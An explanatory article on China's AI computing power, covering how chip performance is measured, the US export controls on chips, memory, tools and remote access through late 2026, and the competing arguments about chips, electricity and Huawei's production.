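# Chinese AI Computing Power: Export Controls, Electricity and Huawei's Chips

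## How AI computing power is measured and what limits it

Chinese AI computing power is the capacity of the specialised processors that companies in China can use to build and run artificial intelligence models. American companies have far more. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales to China of the most capable processors, mainly those designed by the American company Nvidia, and of the machines for making them. China's leading designer is Huawei, an electronics and telecommunications company that sells its AI processors under the name Ascend. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output, measured by arithmetic speed, will be less than 4% of Nvidia's.

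Analysts disagree about why the gap exists and how long it will last. Some attribute it to export controls, some expect China's plentiful electricity to be decisive, and others point to Beijing's own preference for domestic chips. Much of this argument relies on figures that are hard to interpret without knowing the units.

### Training a model and running it

A large language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Training sets their values. Software feeds the model trillions of words of text, compares its prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error.

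Suppose a training run needs 2 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that is the standard for comparisons in this field, can perform just under 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. One H100 running at 40% of that peak would need about 8,000 years. Finishing in 100 days would take about 29,000 of them. Memory is a second reason for using many chips. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, while a trillion parameters at one byte each fill 1,000 gigabytes, and the working data of training takes up several times more.

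These chips have to work together, each processing part of the text or part of the model. They exchange results at every step because the next step starts from the updated parameters, so one slow link delays all of them. Epoch AI explains that at the scale of tens of thousands of chips, communication takes up a growing share of the time, and the arithmetic units are idle while they wait for data.

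AI developers need computing power for experiments and for serving users, as well as for final training runs. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes from media reports that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments. A developer short of chips can therefore try fewer ideas, even if it has enough for the final run.

Running a finished model is called inference, and it has two stages that strain a chip in different ways. In prefill, the chip reads the prompt. In decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 140 billion operations per token, or two per parameter. In prefill, a single H100 can process all the tokens of a 2,000-token prompt together. It fetches the 70 gigabytes of parameters from memory once, which takes about 21 milliseconds,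 and does about 140 milliseconds of arithmetic, so prefill time depends mainly on the chip's arithmetic speed.

In decode, by contrast, the chip spends most of its time fetching data. Each new token depends on the one before, so the chip must fetch all 70 gigabytes again for every token. This takes another 21 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. Operators reduce the time spent fetching per user by serving many users at once, so that they share each fetch. But the chip must also separately read each conversation's KV cache, a store of intermediate results. Decode therefore depends heavily on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor. The two stages differ enough that Huawei designed a separate version of its 2026 chip for each.

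### Inside an AI chip

"Chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished package that contains several. The logic die does the arithmetic. Its speed depends on how many arithmetic units it has, how fast they run, and how well the rest of the package supplies them with data. The process node, a generation of manufacturing technology named in nanometres, determines how densely a factory can pack transistors. A die can be no larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more silicon put several dies side by side.

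High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits next to the logic dies. Manufacturers make it by thinning ordinary memory (DRAM) dies and stacking them, which fits a lot of capacity into a small footprint. The logic dies and memory stacks rest on an interposer, usually a slice of silicon that does no computing but carries dense copper wiring. This wiring gives the memory more connections than it could have on a normal circuit board. Nvidia's Blackwell generation joins two large logic dies and eight HBM stacks in this way.

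Data enters and leaves a logic die along its edges. Doubling the die's width and height quadruples its area, and hence its arithmetic capacity, but only doubles the edge available for memory connections. As chips get faster, their data supply therefore tends to fall further behind what their arithmetic requires.

Outside the package, data transfer gets slower with distance. In a current Nvidia system, each processor reads its own memory at about 8,000 gigabytes a second, sends data to the other 71 processors in its rack at 900, and sends data to other racks at 100. Engineers call the fast network within the rack the scale-up domain. Good software keeps the parts of a job that exchange the most data within this domain.

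### Number formats

Chips store each value in a fixed number of bits. FP16 uses 16 bits and can represent about 65,000 values, FP8 uses 8 bits and can represent at most 256, and FP4 uses 4 bits and can represent at most 16. FP stands for floating point, the computer's version of scientific notation. Halving the bits halves the memory a model takes up and the data that has to move, and typically lets the same chip do twice as many operations per second. It also increases rounding error, which can ruin a long training run.

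Developers therefore adopt shorter formats slowly. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) found that 16-bit formats reached half of newly trained models after about three years, and projected that FP8 could become the standard for training by around 2028, with FP4 still too unstable. The major laboratories may have moved faster. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a running database, treats 8-bit formats as already widely used there for both training and inference.

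A peak speed is therefore meaningful only if its number format is given. The reference page *peak FLOPS* calculates the H100's FP16 speed by multiplying 528 arithmetic blocks by 1,024 operations per clock tick and 1.83 billion ticks a second, which gives 989 trillion operations a second. The FP8 speed is 1,979 trillion. Nvidia's product page lists twice as much for each format, 1,979 trillion for FP16 and 3,958 trillion for FP8. According to a footnote in Nvidia's 2023 datasheet, these larger figures assume "sparsity", in which the chip skips numbers that the developer has set to zero in a regular pattern, and they halve without it. The figures without sparsity, called dense, are the ones to compare.

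Comparing chip speeds measured in different number formats can hide a factor of two or more. In FP8, an 8-bit format, Huawei's Ascend 950 has a peak of about 1,000 trillion operations a second, half the H100's speed. The Ascend's peak of about 2,000 trillion, which matches the H100's FP8 figure, is for FP4, a 4-bit format.

### H100-equivalents and total processing performance

To add up unlike chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). The method in Epoch AI's database is to divide a chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiply by the number of chips. For 100,000 of the Ascends just mentioned:

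1,000 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 0.505, and 0.505 × 100,000 ≈ 50,500 H100e

Estimates of computing power can be uncertain even when the number of chips is known, because published speeds for a chip can vary. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) cites FP16 speeds of 280 to 400 trillion operations per second for an older Huawei chip, the Ascend 910B, depending on the variant. A batch of 100,000 could therefore provide between 28,000 and 40,000 H100e.

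American export law uses a different unit, total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines. The Bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports. Its formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third) in trillions a second. The 2 is there because the industry counts each such step as two operations. The law takes dense speeds only, adds up all the processing units on the chip, and uses whichever format gives the highest result. For the H100 in FP8, the doubled MacTOPS figure is the familiar 1,979, so:

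1,979 × 8 = 15,832

In FP16, the H100's TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824, almost the same. Multiplying by the bit length cancels the speed that a chip gains from shorter numbers. Dividing TPP by about 15,800 usually gives H100e. The Ascend 950 has 1,000 × 8 = 8,000 TPP, which is again about half an H100.

### What the peak figures leave out

Both units measure theoretical arithmetic performance, which can be a misleading guide to a chip's usefulness. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with the export rules, has weak arithmetic performance but unusually high memory bandwidth. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, counts roughly 1.5 million H20s as only 224,000 H100e, about 0.15 each, but judges the H20 arguably better than an H100 at serving a model's users. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review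 Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) pairs TPP with a separate limit on memory bandwidth. Higher bandwidth lets developers train larger models and get more out of each chip, according to IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*.

The H100e count also leaves out networking speed. Nvidia's H800, an earlier model for China, had slower links between chips than the H100 but about the same arithmetic speed, so ChinaTalk counts each H800 as one H100e.

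Software can matter more than either. Epoch AI cites measurements by the research firm SemiAnalysis of one type of Nvidia rack, which produced 1,920 tokens a second per processor with one serving program and 9,228, nearly five times as many, with another. The rack's computing power in H100e was the same in both cases.

Hardware failures also limit usable computing power. In a training run across thousands of chips, one failure can halt the job and force it to restart from the last saved copy. Larger networks have more switches and optical parts that can fail. Most totals also include burnt-out chips, since analysts rarely know how many there are.

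Because of these omissions, H100e understates the H20's value for inference and probably overstates the value of Huawei's chips, whose software is less mature than Nvidia's. Epoch AI still regards operations per second as the most useful measure, which seems right for large gaps. A 25-fold difference in H100e is very likely to be real, but a difference of 20% or 30% is too small to show much.

### A simple model of usable compute

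One identity holds these pieces together:

usable compute = number of chips × performance per chip × share of peak actually achieved

with a ceiling, because an operator cannot run more chips than the available power allows. The factors multiply, so moderate handicaps compound. In Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia and each delivers roughly a seventh of the performance, which leaves Huawei about 25 times behind. That comparison omits the third factor, the share of peak achieved.

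For the ceiling, an H100 draws up to 700 watts. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb a data centre needs about twice the rated power of its AI chips, once one adds the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling, so each H100 takes up about 1.4 kilowatts. (Some sources quote only IT power, the electricity for the computers without cooling and other overhead, and the two kinds of figure do not mix.)

Suppose a company has a 140-megawatt site that can run 100,000 H100s, but it owns only 60,000. Chips are its binding constraint, meaning that more chips would increase its computing power now, but more of any other input, such as a new power line, would not. If the company buys another 60,000 chips, 20,000 will be unused because the site can't power them. Power is then the binding constraint, and buying more chips would not increase computing power.

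Suppose instead that the company can get only a chip that is half as fast as the H100 but uses as much electricity. The site can still run 100,000 chips, but they amount to only 50,000 H100e. To match 100,000 H100s, the company would need 200,000 chips and 280 megawatts. Because weaker chips like these need more electricity for the same computing power, a shortage of good chips can make electricity a limit too.

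A factory's output is also limited by its scarcest component. A manufacturer with enough logic dies for a million packages but enough HBM for only 300,000 can finish only 300,000. Epoch AI thinks that HBM currently limits Huawei's production, and that the weakness of each chip will matter more by 2028. Analysts who name different constraints can therefore both be right if they are describing different years.

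### Production, stock and access

Estimates of the gap between the United States and China also differ because they count different things. The figure of less than 4% given at the start compares one year's production by two companies, so it leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and all the Nvidia chips that Chinese firms already own or rent.

Installed stock is the sum of past deliveries minus chips that have worn out, and most of it comes from recent years. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If sales had always grown at that rate, the latest year would account for 60% of everything ever sold and the latest two years for 84%. A country that falls behind in deliveries will therefore soon fall behind in stock. There is some delay because, as You and colleagues caution, chips sold are not necessarily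 running yet.

The widest count takes in all the compute that a country's firms can reach, wherever the chips are. ChinaTalk puts this at about 2.8 million H100e for China, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million:

| Source of compute | Median estimate (H100e) |
|---|---|
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chips abroad, used by remote access | 1,026,000 |

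ChinaTalk compares its total with Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million H100e for all chips from the leading designers. These estimates put Chinese-designed chips at under 5% of the world's compute, all chips inside China at about 9%, and all compute Chinese firms can access at about 14%. The last figure involves the most guesswork because cloud companies do not publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers. Estimates for individual companies have the same problem, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns.

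A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). The reader quoted the figure without a number format. It would equal 1.6 million H100e if measured in dense FP16, or about 800,000 if measured in FP8.

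## What US export controls keep from China

Most of the controls are in the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security can amend without a vote in Congress. The regulations usually require a licence for a sale rather than forbid it outright, and they state how officials will judge applications. For the most capable chips, the standard has usually been a "presumption of denial", meaning officials normally refuse. The more lenient standard is "case-by-case review".

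The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad. If a foreign factory makes a listed item with American technology, software or machines, the item needs a US licence as though it came from the United States. Practically every advanced chip factory uses such machines. Without the rule, the controls would miss nearly all the relevant chips, because factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's processors and South Korean companies make most of the world's HBM.

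The controls affect different factors in the identity given earlier, in which usable compute depends on the number of chips and the performance of each:

| What the controls block | Main dates | Effect on the number of chips | Effect on performance per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | October 2022, October 2023 | Fewer imports | Only weak models are freely available |
| Chipmaking tools | October 2022, December 2024 | Less factory capacity, more defective dies | Older process nodes |
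| High-bandwidth memory | December 2024 | Fewer finished packages | Slower memory |
| Foundry services | 2020 (Huawei), October 2023, January 2025, November 2026 | No foreign factory capacity | Older process nodes |
| Rented computing power | November 2026 | Fewer chips within reach abroad | Less access to the newest chips |

### Finished chips

Under the rule of October 7, 2022, a chip needed a licence if it exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed (4,800 TPP) and the speed of its links to other chips (600 gigabytes a second). Nvidia kept selling to China by making the H800, which had slower links.

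A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the rule. It dropped the link-speed test, so any chip of 4,800 TPP or more (about 30% of an H100) needed a licence. It also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. Without this test, a company could have sold China many small, fast dies, each under the TPP limit, to be joined together later. A second tier with lighter requirements began at 2,400 TPP, or at 1,600 TPP for chips with a density of at least 3.2.

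Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had 2,368 TPP and a density of about 2.9, just under both lower limits. The 2023 rule cut the arithmetic speed of the best Nvidia chip China could freely buy to about a seventh of an H100's. The rule did not limit memory bandwidth, and the H20 reads its memory at 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 3,350 for the H100, so China lost much more training capacity per chip than inference capacity.

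### Chipmaking tools

The October 2022 rule also required licences for tools going to Chinese factories that make advanced chips, including logic chips at the 14- or 16-nanometre nodes and below. The most important tool is the lithography machine, which projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and it has never shipped one to China. SMIC, China's leading contract chip manufacturer, relies on older machines that use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres.

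A factory can still print fine patterns with the longer wavelength by splitting one layer into several exposures. Each extra exposure takes machine time, so the factory can process fewer wafers. It also adds a chance of misalignment, which lowers the yield (the share of dies that work). The method gets harder with each new node. Restrictions on lithography therefore reduce both the number of Chinese chips and the performance of each one.

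US export controls need the cooperation of allied governments to work. The Netherlands and Japan control their own companies' exports, and their lists have not always matched the American one. When the US Bureau of Industry and Security extended its controls on foreign-made chipmaking tools in December 2024, it exempted both countries.

### High-bandwidth memory

The same December 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), introduced the controls on HBM. It restricts memory stacks with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of their area. A stack on the H100 supplies about 670 gigabytes a second from roughly 110 square millimetres, about three times the limit. Every type of HBM then in production exceeded the limit.

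The export control on HBM mainly reduces the number of chips Huawei can make. Epoch AI thinks HBM currently limits Huawei's production. Slower domestic memory can fill part of the gap, but it reduces performance, mostly in decode. The control doesn't cover memory already packaged with a processor, so China still gets HBM in every H20 or H200 that the US allows in.

### Foundry services

Most chip designers own no factory and pay a foundry to make their dies. The leading foundry, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures for Nvidia. US rules cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security added two Chinese developers of AI chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to its list of restricted companies. Foundries then needed a licence to supply them (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*).

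Lists of names have an obvious weakness, since an unlisted company can place an order for a listed one. In 2024 it emerged that TSMC had made dies for another Chinese designer that ended up in Huawei's Ascend processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) responded by reversing the burden of proof. Foundries must now presume that any logic die made at the 16-nanometre node or below is a restricted data-centre chip. They can overcome the presumption if the designer has approved or authorised status, or if a trusted packager confirms that the finished chip is too small to be a serious AI accelerator, with fewer than 30 billion transistors in the standard case. (An H100 has 80 billion.)

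None of this stops SMIC from making Huawei's chips. The US can slow that work only through the tools and materials SMIC buys.

### The H20 reversal

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20, or any chip that matched its memory or link bandwidth. The requirement stopped sales, and it was the first time Washington had restricted a chip for its bandwidth rather than its processing power. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration reversed itself three months later and assured Nvidia that shipments could resume. In August, Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such chip sales to China. Beijing soon discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips.

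### The terms for the H200

On December 8, 2025, President Trump went much further, announcing that the US would allow sales of the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and faster memory. Its TPP is nearly seven times that of the H20 and about twice that of Huawei's Ascend 950.

The terms appeared in the Federal Register (2026) on January 15. Chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth moved from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. These limits are just above the specifications of AMD's MI325X, at roughly 20,900 TPP and 6,000 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's Blackwell chips exceed both. An exporter also has to meet several conditions:

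- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received. If Americans had bought a million H200s, China could get 500,000.
- The exports may not delay American orders or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American users.
- An independent laboratory must test a sample of each batch inside the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own cloud customers, and the exporter must list remote users from China and seven other countries, among them Russia and Iran.

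Because of the testing condition, chips made in Taiwan pass through American customs. According to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), they would presumably owe a 25% tariff on entry. The government probably collects its share when the chips enter the country because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

The softer standard applies only to direct exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. The presumption of denial still applies to H200s for a Chinese company's data centre elsewhere, such as in Malaysia.

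Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told Congress on July 14, 2026 that chip exports so far were "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Kessler also pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people familiar with the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Shipments did grow, however. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, in its latest quarter.

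On November 18, Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China, and it left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast. Its chief executive did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). As of early December 2026, the January licensing policy is still in force, but Nvidia isn't using it.

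### Chinese companies outside China

Since November 2023 the licence requirement has also covered companies headquartered in China wherever they operate, because they could otherwise receive the same goods in another country. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, would have gone further by requiring licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with countries sorted into tiers. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that rule, and some exporters apparently concluded that the requirement for Chinese subsidiaries abroad had lapsed too.

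The Bureau corrected this only on May 31, 2026. Its guidance, summarised in *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026), was that the 2023 requirement had remained in force throughout. ("D:5" is the regulations' label for countries under a US arms embargo, including China.) Nobody outside the companies knows how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought in the meantime. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that data centres did not have to stop using chips they already had.

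### The rule of November 2026

The law had long permitted Chinese companies to rent computing capacity. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which the Bureau concluded that the export regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network, a view it reaffirmed in 2014. A Chinese developer that could not import Blackwell chips could therefore lawfully train a model on thousands of them in Southeast Asia, provided that someone else owned them.

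The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip to get a licence if they know that a data centre will use it to provide "a significant volume of computing power" to a company headquartered in China. This applies wherever the data centre is located. Officials will review applications case by case. As an interim final rule, it took effect on November 19, before the public had commented, and comments are open until January 19, 2027. Following an executive order, the text uses "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence".

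Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant volume as 12 million TPP. With the H100 at 15,832 TPP:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

The limit is therefore about 760 H100s, which would draw around one megawatt, or about 330 Blackwell chips, which would fill between four and five of Nvidia's 72-processor racks. At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to complete the earlier example of a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations. A Chinese company that stays below the threshold can run experiments and serve a moderate number of users, but it can't train a frontier model.

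Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between buildings, because the rule adds together linked data centres, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. Sites without such links seem to count separately, so a Chinese company could perhaps rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. That might work for inference, where one user's request doesn't depend on another's. But it would be an awkward way to replace what Chinese companies rent abroad now, which is about a million H100e by ChinaTalk's median estimate, or some 1,350 times the threshold.

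The licence requirement also applies if an operator buys chips for European customers and later switches them to Chinese ones above the threshold. Data centres that already served Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. This exemption could matter a good deal to China's large internet companies, but it also gives them a reason to describe as much of their rented capacity as possible as being for recommender systems.

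A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Bureau sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. This applies to all customers except American-headquartered companies, which are exempt if the exporter files reports. So an American cloud company can keep equipping its Malaysian data centre without this licence, but it still needs a licence if it intends to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list.

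The rule also makes the foundry presumption harder to overcome. Designers located or headquartered in places that need a licence for AI chips now have fewer ways to show that a die is harmless. The stated aim is to oversee companies from those places that use advanced factories in third countries. The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, which no administration enforced, along with its controls on the parameters of trained AI models.

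Unusually, the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. The week before, Caputo and Curi (2026) had reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that Trump approved curbs on Nvidia's sales to China three times while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who oversees the Bureau, stalled them. A rule drafted without the agency that has to grant the licences could be enforced unevenly, and its effect will depend heavily on how officials use their discretion.

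### What remains legal or disputed

Chinese companies may still rent below the threshold, rent any amount for recommender systems, and apply for licences to do more. They may also use data centres in the United States. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that a Chinese company can legally build one there and use it from abroad. The rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not cover a sale from one American address to another. This gap is odd because it would apply to the best chips.

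The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier data-centre deployments as significant but contestable. Operators who rented to Chinese companies can cite the opinions of 2009 and 2014, and Wiley, another law firm, reads the new rule as narrowing that position without overturning it entirely. It is also unclear how regulators will decide that two sites are "linked", and Morrison Foerster advises the industry to consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up sites.

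### Bills in Congress

The agency that wrote these rules can also relax them, as the H20 and H200 decisions showed. Several bills would put more of the policy into statute. The Remote Access Security Act, introduced by Republican representative Michael Lawler, would extend the export-control law to remote access and give the November rule a firmer legal basis. The House passed it 369 to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, and it now awaits action in the Senate.

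Other proposals in the Senate would let Congress review licences for advanced AI chips and would have the Commerce Department track where the chips go, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Congressional review would directly affect H200 licences, which the administration now decides alone.

The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to adopt American restrictions on sales of chipmaking tools to Chinese chipmakers. The Dutch government joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on chip supply, in June 2026, but *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win* (Martindale, 2026) reports continuing tension over the bill. The MATCH Act and the Remote Access Security Act were both still pending on December 4, 2026. The MATCH Act would probably affect Huawei's output more in the long run, because it would restrict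 the machines that SMIC needs to expand, while the remote access bill affects only foreign chips.

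## Three views of what holds China back

The three views of China's computing gap focus on export controls, electricity and Beijing's pursuit of self-reliance, but they can overlap. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued both that cheap electricity makes up for weak chips and that the controls help Huawei.

Many of the best-known advocates have money at stake. Nvidia wants to sell in China, and Huawei gains customers when Nvidia can't. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, competes with the Chinese developers who want more chips. These interests are a reason to check each company's claims against outside estimates, though they don't make the claims wrong.

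### The case that chips are the limit

Supporters of the controls put their case in different ways, but it amounts to this:

1. A developer with more computing power can train better models and run more copies of them.
2. China has enough electricity, money and talent to use far more chips than it has.
3. Chinese factories can't make up the shortage, because the controls deny them the best tools and memory.
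4. So every capable chip that China obtains adds to its computing power, and the United States should keep the controls or tighten them.

McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (a US think tank), that China equals or surpasses the United States in everything AI needs, including electricity generation, except chips. A supporter of the controls can therefore accept most of what others say about China's power stations. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used China's spare electricity as an argument for the controls when he interviewed Huang in April 2026, saying that it lets China get more computing power from every chip that anyone sells it.

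American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors do. McGuire argues that this is mainly because the Chinese companies can't get the chips to fill more data centres. The Chinese companies also earn less from cloud services, which probably explains part of the difference.

Talent is harder to separate from chip supply, because good researchers can reduce the number of chips a task needs. Huang told Patel that better algorithms can improve performance tenfold, while chip technology advances by about 25% a year. He also said that scarcity has pushed Chinese researchers to find such savings. But researchers need chips to test their ideas. If most of a leading laboratory's computing power is used for experiments, as it apparently was at OpenAI in 2024, a shortage of chips also slows the search for better algorithms. McGuire notes that DeepSeek,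 one of China's leading developers, has repeatedly named access to computing power as its biggest constraint.

In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI analysts Blablová and Rahman (2025) looked at 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western hardware. They blame this mainly on how few chips Chinese factories can make, and secondarily on CANN, Huawei's software for programming its Ascend chips, which developers often call unstable and poorly documented. They expected these problems to leave China at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade, unless export controls eroded or Beijing solved several technical problems in record time.

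The controls make the weakness of Huawei's CANN software matter more, because Chinese developers with enough Nvidia chips would have little need for it. Lifting the controls would not improve the software itself.

Blablová and Rahman report only the facts, while McGuire also discusses policy. He estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would have given it more computing power that year than its own factories could supply in any year before 2028 or 2029. He therefore opposed the H200 decision.

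Anthropic adds an argument about timing, according to Rhodium Group's December 2026 research note *Recursive Self-Denial*. AI systems may soon be able to build their successors without human help, which is known as full recursive self-improvement. If the first country to reach that point gains a decisive lead, America's advantage in chips matters most in the few years beforehand. Anthropic also wants limits on how fast the most advanced AI is developed, and on this argument the United States can accept them only if China slows down too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor chipmaking equipment, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

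Leading senators in both parties also want stricter limits. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records their opening statements at the December 3, 2026 hearing. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit.

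One objection is that a national shortage need not stop China's best developer. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Barath Harithas argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for a single laboratory. He thought it could match the largest American training cluster of the time, which had about 100,000 processors, and possibly clusters several times larger. But he expected this approach to fail once one model needs millions of chips. He argues that the controls are meant to make competing more expensive, which they can do without blocking every chip.

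Huang goes further and says that China already has enough computing power. He told Patel that Anthropic had trained Claude Mythos, a model that can find serious security flaws in software, on a "fairly mundane" amount, and that China has plenty of the same kind. Patel replied that there is no single threshold. He argued that extra computing power lets American developers reach each new capability first, which gives others time to fix the flaws, and that a million copies of an AI hacker are more dangerous than a thousand. In principle, Patel seems right that more always helps. But to judge whether the controls are worthwhile, a policymaker would also need to know how many months they delay China, and his argument doesn't establish that.

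### The case that electricity will decide

The weak version of this view is that cheap electricity makes inefficient chips tolerable. The strong version is that electricity will replace chips as the world's bottleneck, to China's advantage. Evidence for one often doesn't support the other.

Huang makes the weak claim. He describes AI as a "five-layer cake" of energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. At an event in December 2025, transcribed in CSIS's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), he said that China has twice as much energy as the United States but is generations behind on chips. He told Patel how one layer can compensate for another: "When you have an abundance of energy, it makes up for chips." His argument has three steps:

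1. Several weak chips, joined by a fast network, can do the work of one strong chip.
2. They use more electricity, but China has plenty and it is cheap.
3. So China can get the computing power it needs from older kinds of chip.

Zhang Ping'an, who runs Huawei's cloud business, similarly describes the company as trading space, bandwidth and energy for computing power, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. China Daily (2026), a state newspaper, presents China's lead in electricity as a strategic counterweight to the chip controls. The Daily Star's *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings* is more guarded, saying that abundant electricity should "in theory" make it easier for companies such as Alibaba to deploy less efficient domestic chips.

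The technical part of this argument is sound, within limits. In the earlier example, an H100 needs about 21 milliseconds to read a model's 70 gigabytes of parameters for each new token. Two chips, each with half the H100's memory bandwidth, can split the parameters and read 35 gigabytes each in the same time. But they then have to exchange results, which adds a delay. Using more, weaker chips puts more load on the network, which is why Huang stresses that Huawei is a networking company.

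But Patel pointed out that the operator still has to get the chips. Huang answered that Huawei had shipped "millions" and that China has plenty of logic dies and of HBM2, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory. His argument about energy therefore depends on a claim about manufacturing that Epoch AI's estimates contradict. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. If those estimates are roughly right, cheap electricity helps China use the chips it has but does little to close the gap.

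Huang also cited Chinese data centres that are "sitting completely empty, fully powered" as proof of China's advantage. *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, an article in the Australian policy journal The Strategist, uses idle data centres to support the opposite conclusion. It blames competition between local governments, speculative building and fragmented infrastructure, and argues that cheap power alone doesn't produce a working computing network. On either account, something other than electricity is keeping those data centres idle. Sites with power but no chips are what one would expect if chips were the binding constraint.

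The strong claim is about the United States as much as China. Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* reports a prediction by Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, that the world will soon make more chips than it can power, except in China. Li (2026), in *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls electricity "Washington's shortest stave". A barrel holds water only up to its shortest stave, so the phrase means that electricity is the binding constraint on the United States.

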